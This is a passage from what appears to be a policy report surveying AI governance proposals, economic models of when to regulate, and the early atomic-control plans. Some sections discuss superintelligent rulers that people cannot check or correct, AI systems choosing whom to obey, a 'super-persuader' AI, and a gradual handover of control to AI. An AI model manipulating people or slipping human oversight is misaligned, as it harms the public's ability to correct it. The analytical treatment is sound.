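Their desideratum of continuity illustrates the problem. It would limit both the concentration of wealth and what they call permutation, in which rich and poor change places. They recommend it only to people who dislike such changes, and add that someone might dislike them because she expects to lose. They concede in a footnote that if everyone swapped positions at random, the poor would gain on average. They reply that people who want to help the poor usually want to reduce inequality, which swapping wouldn't do. That is true of most philosophers, but a poor person, such as a landless farmer, might reasonably accept the swap because he would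 probably be better off.

Other desiderata are neutral only among people who already accept some premise. Someone who is sure that no machine can suffer gives the welfare of digital minds no weight, even if there could be billions of them. The desideratum about drastic measures might require worldwide surveillance, or a single authority that nobody could overthrow. Someone who accepts Ball's principles, set out in OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures*, wants collective action kept as narrow as possible and might consider such an authority a worse danger than the one it was meant to prevent.

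The weights cause a further difficulty because a decision depends on how much each goal matters relative to the others. If a legislator doubles the weight she gives to both safety and rapid progress, she will choose as before whenever the two conflict. Bostrom and colleagues give her good reasons to value both more, but they don't tell her which weight to increase more, which she would need to know to decide how long a licence application may take.

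Their argument about digital voters depends less on the weights anyone assigns. Suppose a society gives the vote to digital minds that are equivalent to people, and one of them copies itself so that the number of copies doubles every day. After 28 days there would be about 268 million copies, more than have voted in any American election. If the copies all vote alike, they could outvote everyone else. The society would therefore have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new persons, or let anyone who can afford enough copies buy an election.

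One remedy they describe would divide a voter's vote among her and any new beings she creates, so the family's total stays the same. A mind with 999 copies would have a thousandth of a vote, and so would each copy. They would also apply this to human children, so an only child would have a larger vote than a child with four siblings. This would prevent anyone from buying an election by making copies of themselves, but voters would no longer have equal votes.

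Theorists have found a conflict among familiar rules, and listed the ways to resolve it, before anyone has built a mind that can be copied. That is more than Hayek or Oakeshott might have expected of theory. People would still have to vote on which resolution to adopt, perhaps before the copying starts.

Bostrom and colleagues leave concrete policies to further research and expect them to depend on who would carry them out. Most of their desiderata are criteria, one of the five levels.

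### Rulers whom nobody can check

These proposals also call for government by people who understand the technology. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers what would happen if nobody understood it. He argues that theories of government assume "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. Rawls expected citizens to be able to assess officials' reasons. The political philosopher Philip Pettit, who defines freedom as not being subject to arbitrary power, expected them to be able to contest what officials do. Citizens could do neither if officials reasoned in ways that no citizen could follow.

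Rost, who directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI and declares this as a competing interest, tests the idea on an imaginary institution. An AI system far more capable than any human institution has authority over one limited matter, such as checking compliance with a treaty. National and local governments keep all their other powers. People can suspend or dissolve the system, and must renew its mandate periodically. Rost also assumes that it at least tries to do its job. He then asks whether it could satisfy six conditions, any one of which he treats as necessary:

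| Condition | What it requires | How Rost classifies the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the justification for its power | Needs new theory |
| Accountability | Someone can make it explain itself and penalise it | Depends on current technical limits |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Depends on current technical limits, though this is disputed |
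| Non-domination | People can effectively contest its decisions | Needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government can't | Might yield to better design |
| Resilience | The rest of government can carry on if it fails | Might yield to better design |

The classification is the most useful part for a designer. Researchers might remove failures that depend on current technical limits, for instance by learning to read what goes on inside AI models. A country could reduce the damage from a single system's failure by using several systems that check one another. But Rost thinks no design can solve the problems of legitimacy and non-domination, because existing theory doesn't explain what justification or control would mean when people can't follow the ruler's reasoning.

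Rost illustrates the problem of legitimacy with COMPAS, a computer program that some American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The company that made COMPAS kept its workings secret. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let judges continue using it in sentencing, provided they received warnings about its limitations. Rost uses "opacity" for cases like this, where people could understand the program if the company showed them how it worked. He contrasts it with incomprehensibility, where people could see every step of the reasoning and still not follow it. He accepts that if a superintelligent system's reasoning turned out to be merely opaque, the problem of legitimacy would become a technical one.

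Having several ways to hold an institution accountable helps less if they tend to fail together. A central bank may be secretive, but legislators can still question its governor and decline to reappoint her. Suppose three such checks each miss an abuse of power 20 percent of the time. If they fail independently, all three will miss it only 0.8 percent of the time. If they all depend on the same officials understanding what the bank did, they will tend to fail together, and the figure could be as high as 20 percent. Rost argues that checks on a superintelligent system would tend to fail together because every one of them would depend on people's ability to evaluate it.

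This insight also applies to more modest institutions. If a licensing body relies on the same team of scientists to test models, brief the commissioners and advise the appeal court, it has only one check on its mistakes, though its designer may have counted three.

Rost's broader argument could be criticized as circular. He takes his conditions from theories of democracy, then applies them to a ruler he has defined as beyond human understanding. He replies that he hasn't rigged the conditions, because they give varied results for existing institutions such as central banks and the European Commission. Those results show that the conditions can distinguish between human institutions, but not that the result for a superintelligent system was ever in doubt. He calls the gap in ability "radical" at the point where overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough for the usual safeguards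 to work, so some safeguards had to fail by definition.

Whether real systems would pass that point remains an empirical question. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 83 and 97 do. If a superintelligent system's recommendations were also easier to check than to produce, people could oversee it without being its equals. A design for a more efficient power grid might be easier to check, but a recommendation to raise taxes now to prevent a war in twenty years would not be.

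The assumption has also had exceptions. Parents and courts make decisions for small children who can't follow their reasons. But other adults can follow those reasons and can remove a child from a cruel parent. This seems to support a weaker version of Rost's claim, that somebody with an interest in the outcome has to be able to check the ruler.

### Designs that borrow from existing institutions

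Other authors get further down the five levels by starting from institutions that people already know how to run. In 2025 Bostrom proposed "Open Global Investment" to govern the development of AGI. Private companies would build AGI under their home country's regulation and let investors worldwide buy their shares. He compared this with a secret government programme like the Manhattan Project and with international projects like CERN, the European physics laboratory. Much of his case is practical, since companies are already building AI and people already know how to enforce contracts and shareholders' rights.

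This proposal is much more definite than the 2020 desiderata, and most of the extra detail comes from company law. It fits some of those desiderata better than others. People who don't know which country will succeed can use shares as insurance against being left out, which the earlier paper recommended. But a share sold at a fair price doesn't compensate the buyer for a risk, because she has paid for what she gets. The girl in Azerbaijan has nothing to invest. Her government could buy $100 of shares for each of its roughly ten million citizens, for about a billion dollars in total, but the proposal would then protect her only if her government was willing and honest.

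*A Roadmap for Governing AI*, an occasional paper from Harvard, starts from power-sharing liberalism, an approach associated with the political theorist Danielle Allen, which holds that people need a real share in power as well as protection from it. The paper aims for human flourishing and objects to treating AI governance as a way of reacting to harms and defending the status quo. It takes flourishing to require stable democracy and economic empowerment, so it recommends large investments in public goods, government staff and democracy. It then derives a series of tasks for governments and suggests how to carry them out.

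This would change a licensing body's purpose and who sits on its board. Besides deciding which models are too dangerous to train, the body might spend part of its fees on giving universities access to powerful computers. This second aim is more attractive than preventing disasters, and it probably relies less on predictions about superintelligence, since democracies benefit from competent staff whatever AI turns out to do. But the body would need a way to choose between the two aims when money is short.

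In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue that governments regulate AI as something familiar, such as a product, a platform or a piece of infrastructure, and that each comparison produces its own rules and misses part of the problem. They suggest treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, beside the people, the state and business. Their reason is that these systems already screen job applicants and decide on loans, with effects that nobody fully controls. They don't claim that the systems are persons or conscious. They would apply two constitutional principles, the separation of powers and federalism, to all four actors so that each checks the others.

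This approach could let companies blame their AI systems for decisions the companies are responsible for. If a bank's AI system rejects every applicant from one neighbourhood, the bank is still responsible, because it chose the system and could switch it off. Madison's checks also relied on ambitious people defending their own branch of government. An AI system has no such ambition unless someone gives it one, and it isn't obvious that anyone should. The proposal may be most useful for showing where power is moving, which is how Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues use much of it. They note that their mechanisms assume liberal democracies with market economies, so the proposal doesn't cover China.

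### Putting AI systems in office

Some people who work on AI safety would go further and consider giving AI systems real authority. Critics call this "handoverism". Supporters distinguish it from the view that AI should replace humanity. They think human interests should come first, and that people might be better off if trustworthy machines did some of the governing, just as they might be if machines collected the rubbish.

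The most limited version concerns machines that replace soldiers. Officials who share command of them might conspire to overthrow democracy, so developers could train the machines to refuse any order to do so, as people now hope soldiers would. The last safeguard would then be the machines' own commitments. If two candidates both claimed to be president after a disputed election, the machines would in effect choose between them by deciding whom to obey.

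A bolder version would let an AI system run for president. If voters chose a candidate that was honest, wiser than its rivals and free of selfish desires, they would have answered Estlund's question about what makes it the boss. But Bostrom and colleagues argue that consent would no longer mean much in a world with a "super-persuader" that could talk almost anyone into almost anything, and a candidate capable enough to govern better than any human might also be that persuasive. Voters would also need to be able to remove the system, and Rost describes how a limited mandate could grow through democratic steps, as a legislature pleased with the system's work gives it one more responsibility at a time.

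A third possibility is to give every citizen an AI representative that learns her political views, then votes and negotiates for her. She could overrule it at any time. This looks much safer because power stays spread out, but if the representatives passed 500 laws a day, she would need more than 41 hours to check one day's laws at five minutes each. Her right to overrule them would be useful only if the law also limited how many bills they could pass, and the designer would again have to choose a number for that limit.

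Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has rejected government by AI. According to *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), he was responding to an Axios report that linked his company to the idea. He wrote that people have defended autocracy since ancient times by saying that it makes better or faster decisions, and that the case against autocracy applies "word for word" to AI. He distinguished governing from tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug, which he thinks AI should often do. His comparison is strong against a ruler that nobody can remove, but weaker against a representative that a citizen can overrule, because that role is more like a lawyer's than a king's.

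*Being Against Handoverism* also argues that nobody has a good alternative. It describes a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to keep people in charge by using trustworthy AI systems to monitor the others. This would require a limit on how fast AI improves, and Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce one. The article concludes that every plan for avoiding a handover is at least as bad as a handover, except not building superintelligence.

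A handover could also happen without anyone proposing it. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, the text of a Harvard lecture, Dean Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do almost everything better than people, even people with AI to help them. Human managers would only slow the company down, so its owners would have good reason to step aside. If this happened throughout the economy, people would lose control of the economy through a series of sensible business decisions. Ball thinks many people in the industry privately expect this, and that the industry lacks a positive vision of its institutional future.

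*Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, published in the student publication The Harvard Salient, makes the same complaint about Ball. It reports that he suggested restricting knowledge about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry, and objects that few people would want to live under the resulting monopoly. If the report is accurate, his suggestion is also hard to reconcile with his own principle that law should favour individuals and small organisations.

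### The forecasts behind the proposals

*Our Future Is Being Devoured By Feral Thought Experiments* criticizes writers who imagine a coming transformation, treat it as certain, and then interpret the present only as a path towards it. Many of these proposals encourage that habit. The essay argues that nobody can predict the future of AI, even in the hedged way that people predict things they understand fairly well.

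This criticism affects some proposals more than others. Bostrom and colleagues reason conditionally, so if a forecast failed, their conclusions would still be true but useless. A government would be much worse off if it had put AI systems in command of its army because they were forecast to be loyal, and they turned out not to be. A designer can reduce this risk by asking what evidence would show that a forecast had failed, and whether anyone could still reverse the design by then.

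| Proposal | Starting principle | Level it reaches | Forecast it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector field method (Bostrom and colleagues) | People with different values can share a direction of change | Mostly criteria, with a few possible rules | Superintelligence may arrive this century and transform the economy quickly |
| Cognitive comparability (Rost) | People must be able to assess and contest the power over them | Criteria, with suggestions about procedures | Some AI systems will reason in ways that people can't evaluate |
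| Open Global Investment (Bostrom, 2025) | People everywhere should be able to own a share of AGI | Procedures and rules, largely from company law | Private companies will build AGI, and property rights will survive it |
| Power-sharing liberalism (*A Roadmap for Governing AI*) | Technology should serve human flourishing, with power widely shared | Aims and tasks, with suggested ways to carry them out | Democratic governments will be able to steer AI through public investment |
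| Four societal actors (Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues) | Separate centres of power should check one another | Criteria and an outline of who checks whom | AI systems will hold power of their own, and liberal democracies will last |
| AI systems in office | Government exists to serve people's interests, whoever does the governing | Decision procedures | Developers will be able to make AI systems trustworthy, and others will be able to confirm it |

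## Models of when to fix rules and when to wait

A designer who doubts the forecast behind a proposal can wait to see whether it comes true. Waiting also has drawbacks, and economists have built models that weigh them against what people would learn in the meantime. These models show which facts matter when a legislature is deciding whether to create a licensing body now, though they can't be used to determine who should sit on it.

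### Committing, waiting and revising

Suppose a legislature is choosing between two designs for the licensing body, one in which a judge decides each case and one in which a panel of commissioners does. The legislature thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the judge is the right choice. If the right design is worth 100 and the wrong one 20 (all these numbers are invented), permanently committing to the judge has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68.

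If the legislature waits a few years, it will learn which design is right but lose 15 by going without a licensing body until then, so waiting is worth 85.

The legislature could also choose the judge now and add a revision clause, which sets who will review the choice, when, and on what evidence. If the judge was the right choice, the legislature gets the full 100. If not, assume that the body does as badly as having no body until the review, which again reduces the value by 15, and that switching to commissioners reduces it by a further *S*. The expected value is 100 − 0.4 × (15 + *S*), or 94 − 0.4*S*, which beats waiting only if *S* is below 22.5.

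| Option | Value if waiting costs 15 | Value if waiting costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to the judge now | 68 | 68 |
| Wait, then choose | 85 | 50 |
| Choose the judge now, with a revision clause | 94 − 0.4*S* | 80 − 0.4*S* |

If companies were about to release dangerous models, waiting might cause a loss of 50. Committing now would then be better than waiting, as it is whenever that loss exceeds 32. The revision clause would be better still if *S* were below 30.

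The legislature can influence *S*. If licences expire after two years, companies have less to lose from a change in the rules. If they last twenty years, companies that have learned how to win in front of the judge will fight to keep him, and *S* might rise to 40. With waiting at its original cost of 15, the value of the revision clause would then fall to 78, and the legislature would have done better to wait.

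The example also assumes that the legislature learns at the same speed whatever it does. In practice, running a licensing body might be the only way to discover its faults. The same issue arises with the technology itself, and economists who disagree about how people learn of its dangers reach very different conclusions about how fast to adopt it.

### When time alone reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one. The new one improves faster, but it might lead to a disaster, after which it does serious damage in every sector that uses it. Some of those sectors would be unable to switch back to the old technology. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools, which might be unable to stop using language models even after learning that the models harm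 students.

Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. Let *μ* be the estimated probability that one is, and *λ* the rate at which it would arrive. As long as nothing happens, *μ* falls at the rate *λμ*(1 − *μ*). Acemoglu and Lensman start with a *μ* of 20 percent and assume that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 quiet years the estimate falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 to about 3 percent.

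A sector should switch when the extra output it would gain today exceeds the expected loss from being trapped. That expected loss is *μ* × *λ* × *η* × *loss*, where *η* is the chance that the sector can't switch back and *loss* is everything it would lose from then on. With *η* at one half, the chance of being trapped is initially only 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or half a percent a year, but the loss could last forever.

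The best path is therefore gradual, with the least dangerous sectors switching first and the others following after more years without a disaster. If the new technology improves fast enough, adoption also speeds up over time. Halving *μ* roughly doubles the damage that people can risk, so many more sectors can switch when *μ* falls from 2 percent to 1 percent than when it falls from 20 percent to 19.

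A faster-improving technology can call for slower adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman compare a new technology that grows by 2.6 percent a year with one that grows by 3.8 percent, when the old technology grows by 2 percent. The economy should take about 40 years to fully adopt the slower-growing technology and almost 60 to fully adopt the faster-growing one. Under their formula, adoption of the faster-growing technology starts earlier, after about 9 years instead of 18, because it soon outperforms the old one. But its adoption then falls behind, reaching half the economy after about 48 years instead of 35.

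This happens because the damage grows with the technology's power. At a discount rate of 4 percent a year, damage that starts at 1 a year and grows by 2.6 percent a year adds up to 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 71. If it grows by 3.8 percent a year, it adds up to 500. The benefits of the faster technology also grow, but a sector that waits one more year loses only that year's benefit.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the discount rate. At 5 percent, the two totals would be about 42 and 83, so the faster technology would be twice as dangerous to a trapped sector instead of seven times. The effect can also reverse, because faster growth can justify quicker adoption if the new technology still produces more than it destroys after a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that nobody knows the values of their parameters with any confidence, so a legislature shouldn't treat the 40-year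 figure as a recommendation.

Acemoglu and Lensman's analysis of regulation is more useful to a designer. Companies that bear only part of the damage from a technology will adopt it too early, and sectors may adopt it in the wrong order. Social media platforms, for example, might profit from AI-generated disinformation that is disastrous for democracy. A separate tax for each sector could correct this, but the government would need to know the damage in every sector. A single tax for all sectors requires less information but can't change the order in which they adopt. The government could instead ban the technology in high-damage sectors until a set date and let low-damage sectors choose when to adopt it. Acemoglu and Lensman show that if companies in every sector ignore some of the damage they might do, at least one such ban is better than no regulation.

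In this model, delaying the technology requires an institution with the power to hold back the dangerous sectors from the beginning, when the evidence of danger is weakest.

### When people learn only from use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn just as much about the new technology whether or not anyone uses it. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which people discover AI's harms only by using it.

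Gans's model has two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that adopts it. Suppose full adoption produces 10 in each period and, if AI is harmful, does 30 in damage in each period. Suppose also that the government counts second-period results at nine tenths of their value. These numbers are invented, but the method is his. The table shows how much of the economy should adopt AI in the first period.

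| Chance that AI is harmful | Nobody can learn anything | People learn from use and can reverse adoption | People learn from use and can't reverse it | Tests catch half of all harmful technologies, and adoption can't be reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | All | All | 59% | None |
| 35% | None | All | 46% | None |

With a 35 percent chance of harm, full adoption loses 0.5 on average in the first period. If people can reverse it, they should adopt anyway, because they will find out for certain whether AI is harmful. They have a 65 percent chance of being able to earn 10 safely in the second period, and that chance is worth 5.85 today.

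When adoption is irreversible, both governments adopt AI in only part of the economy. The one that thinks the chance of harm is 30 percent would have adopted AI everywhere if it couldn't learn, but it holds back so that less of the economy is stuck with AI if it proves harmful. The more pessimistic government would have adopted nothing, but it tries AI in part of the economy to find out more. Gans concludes that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption, except when an optimistic government can't reverse its choice.

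Waiting looks much better if tests can find the harm before the technology is used. If adoption is irreversible and the chance of harm is 30 percent, waiting for test results beats the best trial in use as long as the tests would catch a harmful technology at least about 35 percent of the time.

The best model depends on the harm. Gans notes that tests before release work well for drugs and buildings but less well when the result depends on how people respond. A school can't find out in a laboratory whether several years of AI tutoring will make students lazier. But testers can check whether a model gives useful instructions for making a dangerous virus, and waiting to find out from use could lead to an epidemic. A licensing body could therefore require tests for virus-making instructions before release, and limited trials for AI tutors. Gans was writing mainly about harms such as job losses,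 misinformation and cyberattacks, so his case for acceleration is weakest for harms like engineered viruses, which are the strongest reason for licensing.

### A rule that works whatever the developer learns

A regulator may not know which kind of learning to expect. A model's developer will probably learn more than the regulator does, and it has reasons to withhold bad news. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for a rule that works reasonably well whatever the developer learns. They judge each rule by its worst result across everything the developer might learn, and they call the rule whose worst result is best "learning robust".

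The answer is to charge the developer a fixed fee to take part and set a hard cap on development, with no extra charge for going further up to that cap.

In another invented example, a technology has a 60 percent chance of being safe. If it is safe, the developer and the public each gain 1 from every unit of development. If it is harmful, the developer loses 1 per unit, and the public loses *l* + 0.05*l*² from *l* units. On today's information, the developer expects to gain 0.2*l* and wants to develop as many units as possible. The public expects 0.2*l* − 0.02*l*². Their combined expected gain is greatest at 10 units, so the cap is 10. The fee is 2, which is all the developer expects to gain from 10 units. The public expects to break even on the technology itself and keeps the fee, so its expected result is at least 2 whatever the developer learns. Without a cap, a developer that could reach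 100 units would do so, and the public would expect to lose 180.

The fee and the cap have separate purposes. Because extra development costs nothing before the cap, the developer responds only to what it learns. If it discovers after 4 units that the technology is harmful, it will stop, as the public would want. A tax on each unit could make the developer stop when the public would rather it continued.

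The cap protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. A developer may be just confident enough to continue when the public, if it knew the same facts, would want to stop. Without a cap, the worst case is a long series of steps, each with some chance of revealing a disaster. Each step that reveals none makes the developer a little more confident, so it takes the next one. In some of their examples, the public's possible loss has no limit.

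The proof relies on two observations. First, if the developer learns nothing, no rule can give the public more than the combined gain at the best level of development, because a developer that expected to lose would refuse to take part. The fee and cap give the public exactly this amount. Second, new information can't make the public worse off on average, because it changes the result only when it persuades the developer to stop early, which the public also wants.

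The result depends on several assumptions:

- The developer and the regulator start with the same estimate of how likely the technology is to be safe.
- Both want more development as they become more confident, and the developer always wants at least as much as the regulator does.
- The regulator can see how far development has gone and can enforce the cap.
- Nobody can undo development.
- The fee can't depend on whether the technology later turns out to be harmful, perhaps because this takes too long to discover or because the company couldn't pay for the damage.

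Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the same kind of rule remains best if the regulator is unsure of the developer's profits, or if the developer has to pay for its information. They don't consider several developers in competing countries. A cap on one company would protect the public much less if a rival abroad could exceed it.

Unlike the philosophical arguments, the theory here specifies a rule in advance, but only the rule's form. If the public didn't care about the money from the fee, the cap in the example would fall from 10 units to 5, and a different estimate of safety would also change it. Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest that the level of development could be measured by the number of computing operations used in training. Their theorem would then support setting a limit on training, as some draft treaties do, but it couldn't settle the thousandfold disagreement about how high the limit should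 be.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider a regulator that learns. The cap should then move as the regulator becomes more or less confident, and it should respond only to the regulator's own evidence, since a developer will always be tempted to say its technology is safe. This revision clause specifies when the cap should change and on what evidence, but it is of little use unless the regulator employs people who can evaluate the technology themselves. They compare their rule to the "regulatory sandboxes" in which many governments let companies test products under supervision, though real sandboxes often lack a hard cap, and their measured effects are a separate question.

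### Problems that later AI systems can't solve

A regulator that can revise its rules still has to do so in time. Some people who expect superintelligence think there is little point in designing institutions for it now. They argue that an aligned superintelligence, meaning one that reliably pursues the aims people give it, can design better institutions than people can, and that the institutions won't matter if it isn't aligned.

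In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) reject this argument. They think AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years, and they accept that people should leave some work until AI can help. For example, they see limited value in preparing now for advanced nanotechnology, which will probably arrive late. But they describe several situations in which waiting for AI's help would fail.

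A problem may arise before there is a superintelligence to help solve it. For example, a small group could use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country, and would then also control any superintelligence that came later. Nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power.

Some opportunities also close early. The last major treaty on outer space has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged, so rules that governments agree on soon could still apply when companies start mining asteroids. It also takes years to negotiate treaties and train officials, and a president who takes office just before superintelligence arrives may still be in office when it does.

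The most interesting argument is that people can make some agreements only while they don't know who will win. Rawls had to imagine a veil of ignorance, but the United States and China really don't know which of them will build superintelligence first. Suppose each values a share of the world's resources at the square root of that share. A guaranteed fifth is worth about 0.45, and a one-in-five chance of everything is worth 0.2. A country with a one-in-five chance of winning would therefore prefer the guarantee, but once it has won, it has no reason to share.

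This shows why the two countries might sign an agreement early, but the winner would have to keep it after its reason for signing had disappeared. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very hard and hope that AI could help. Unless it does, a treaty signed before either country knows who will win would be another of Madison's parchment barriers, a written limit that the winner could ignore.

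A treaty that lasts 60 years also preserves its mistakes. One proposed remedy is a rule that takes effect only under stated conditions. For example, a limit on claiming resources in space might begin once the space economy reached 1 percent of the size of the Earth's. Another proposal is to agree in advance on what would count as the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Governments could accept rules like these more easily, because they would give up little if the explosion never came. But somebody would have to measure how much of the researchers' work AI was doing, and companies close to the threshold would have a reason to dispute the result.

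*Radical Optionality*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, reaches a similar view but assumes greater uncertainty. It argues that governments should build the capacity to govern transformative AI now, because people are profoundly uncertain about what the technology will be able to do and building that capacity takes years. In the earlier example, hiring and training staff today would reduce both the cost of waiting and the cost of switching, whichever design the legislature eventually chose.

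### Slow diffusion and resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect governments to have more time. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI is a powerful but ordinary technology. The Berkman Klein Center's short summary of their view, also titled *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compares AI to electricity. Before a new capability affects the economy, people have to build products, reorganise workplaces and deal with regulations. In slides with the same title, Narayanan expects the transformation to take decades.

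If they are right, legislators can correct most rules about work and the economy as they go along. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight Institute in May 2026, is a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson had accepted their view of the labour market, citing average economic growth, unemployment below 5 percent, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. These figures fit slow diffusion so far, but national averages can hide losses among smaller groups, such as people looking for their first job.

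AI models have kept improving quickly since 2025, so no legislature should plan on their capabilities standing still. This doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which is about what happens after a capability exists. Rapid improvement matters much more for misuse because, as they point out, attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so slow diffusion gives no protection against them.

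Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to misuse of AI is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. After computer worms caused billions of dollars of damage, people improved browsers and operating systems, paid researchers to report flaws and installed updates faster, rather than restricting access to the internet. They recommend defending against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker uses AI.

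They contrast this with nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous capabilities out of most people's hands. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and they think rivals can match the best models within months. A government that wanted to stop this would have to license releases and restrict openly available models, and might end up controlling what researchers can publish. In the 1990s, for example, the American government treated encryption software as a weapon and investigated a programmer for releasing it. It later gave up most of these controls, and encryption made online banking possible.

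Narayanan and Kapoor call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts before there is evidence of harm, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. A licensing body would do the first two. It wouldn't bypass normal government if a legislature created it by an ordinary vote and courts could overrule it, so by their test it is less extraordinary than an emergency order. They also accept that testing models before release could help by giving defenders time to prepare. How much a few months' delay helps depends on the defence. Software companies can fix many flaws in that time, but a country can't replace the computers in all its hospitals.

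One advantage of resilience is that it depends less on forecasts. A DNA screening service can work without anyone knowing which model will be dangerous or how much computing power was used to train it. But it does need laws, money and cooperation between agencies, which Narayanan and Kapoor concede the American government is bad at providing. Resilience therefore needs early institutions as much as licensing does, though more familiar ones. It also helps less against a harm from which nobody could recover.

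A review in Jotwell adds that their argument doesn't cover laws against harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes. Legislators can act on those harms without a forecast.

A legislature can act without first deciding which side is right about how fast AI will spread. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their forecast as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. The median is a poor guide when a less likely outcome would be much worse. Suppose that in the earlier example there is an 80 percent chance that AI spreads slowly and waiting costs 15, and a 20 percent chance that it spreads fast and waiting costs 120. The median cost is 15, which favours waiting over committing. But the average cost is 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 120 = 36, so waiting is worth 64 and committing is worth 68. Choosing now with a revision clause is better than either if switching costs less than 44.

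## Four historical attempts to design institutions early

Choosing early and revising later is worthwhile only if switching is easy, and so far this report has used an invented number for how difficult switching is. In at least four historical cases, governments or scientists designed an institution for a new technology before many people were using it, and their successors had to decide how much of the design to keep.

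### Atomic energy

In January 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its government had already promised to seek international control of them. A committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, asked five consultants to work out how this could be done. David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power company, chaired the group, which also included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three company executives. After about seven weeks they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. They offered it as "a place to begin, a foundation on which to build".

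The consultants knew that uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, so anyone who wanted a bomb had to start with uranium ore. They also knew that fuelling a power station and making a bomb follow the same steps most of the way.

They first considered a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and be enforced by inspectors, but came to think it couldn't work. Guarding a single enrichment plant (which concentrates the uranium used in bombs) against misuse by its own government would take about 300 inspectors, who would have to question people of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked. Talented engineers wouldn't want such a job, so the inspectors would fall behind the people they were watching. An inspector who did find a plant would still have to judge what its owners intended to do with the product.

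Barnard and colleagues therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would carry out every dangerous activity: mining uranium, enriching it, making plutonium and studying explosives. Countries and companies could do the rest under licence. Inspectors would have a much simpler task, because any uranium mine not run by the authority would be a violation, whatever its owner said the ore was for.

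The design rested on the principle that rivalry between nations was the source of the danger, so nations had to give up the dangerous work. The consultants derived six criteria from this principle. One was that no country should be far behind the others if the plan collapsed, so they wanted the authority to spread its plants around the world. They also set some rules by listing which activities were dangerous and which were safe. But they left others to work out how the authority would be held accountable, and they declined to say when the United States should stop making bombs.

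The list classed some power reactors as safe on the assumption that engineers could "denature" their fuel by mixing in other forms of the same element that make it unsuitable for bombs. Within two weeks of the list's publication, a Department of State press release, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), carried a statement by twelve of the bomb project's scientists, including Oppenheimer. They warned that denaturing some materials would only make a bomb weaker, and that a country with a suitable separation plant could reverse the process within months. We now know that denaturing doesn't work for the plutonium that reactors produce, though most power stations do run on uranium too dilute for a bomb. Barnard and colleagues had expected to get details like this wrong. They wrote that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed", and gave the authority the job of redrawing it.

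They also thought people might never learn to reproduce on Earth the reactions that power the sun, but the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, which uses such reactions, in 1952. The plan could probably have survived this mistake, because a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off and therefore needs uranium. This shows the value of a control point that every route to the weapon passes through. Computing power may be a less dependable control point for AI, since better algorithms can reduce how much of it a developer needs.

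President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan to the United Nations. Baruch told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (*The Baruch Plan*, 1946). According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), he had changed the consultants' design. He left more of the mining and refining to private industry, demanded swift punishment for violators, and wanted to abolish the veto that the Soviet Union could use to block such punishment. He also wanted the plan to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium, while the United States kept its bombs until the end of the process.

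Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, thought this would make the Soviet Union give up its only two bargaining advantages at the start, before the United States had decided whether to continue. Those advantages were American ignorance of Soviet research and of Soviet uranium. Wallace also thought the argument about the veto was pointless, because if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Security Council decided.

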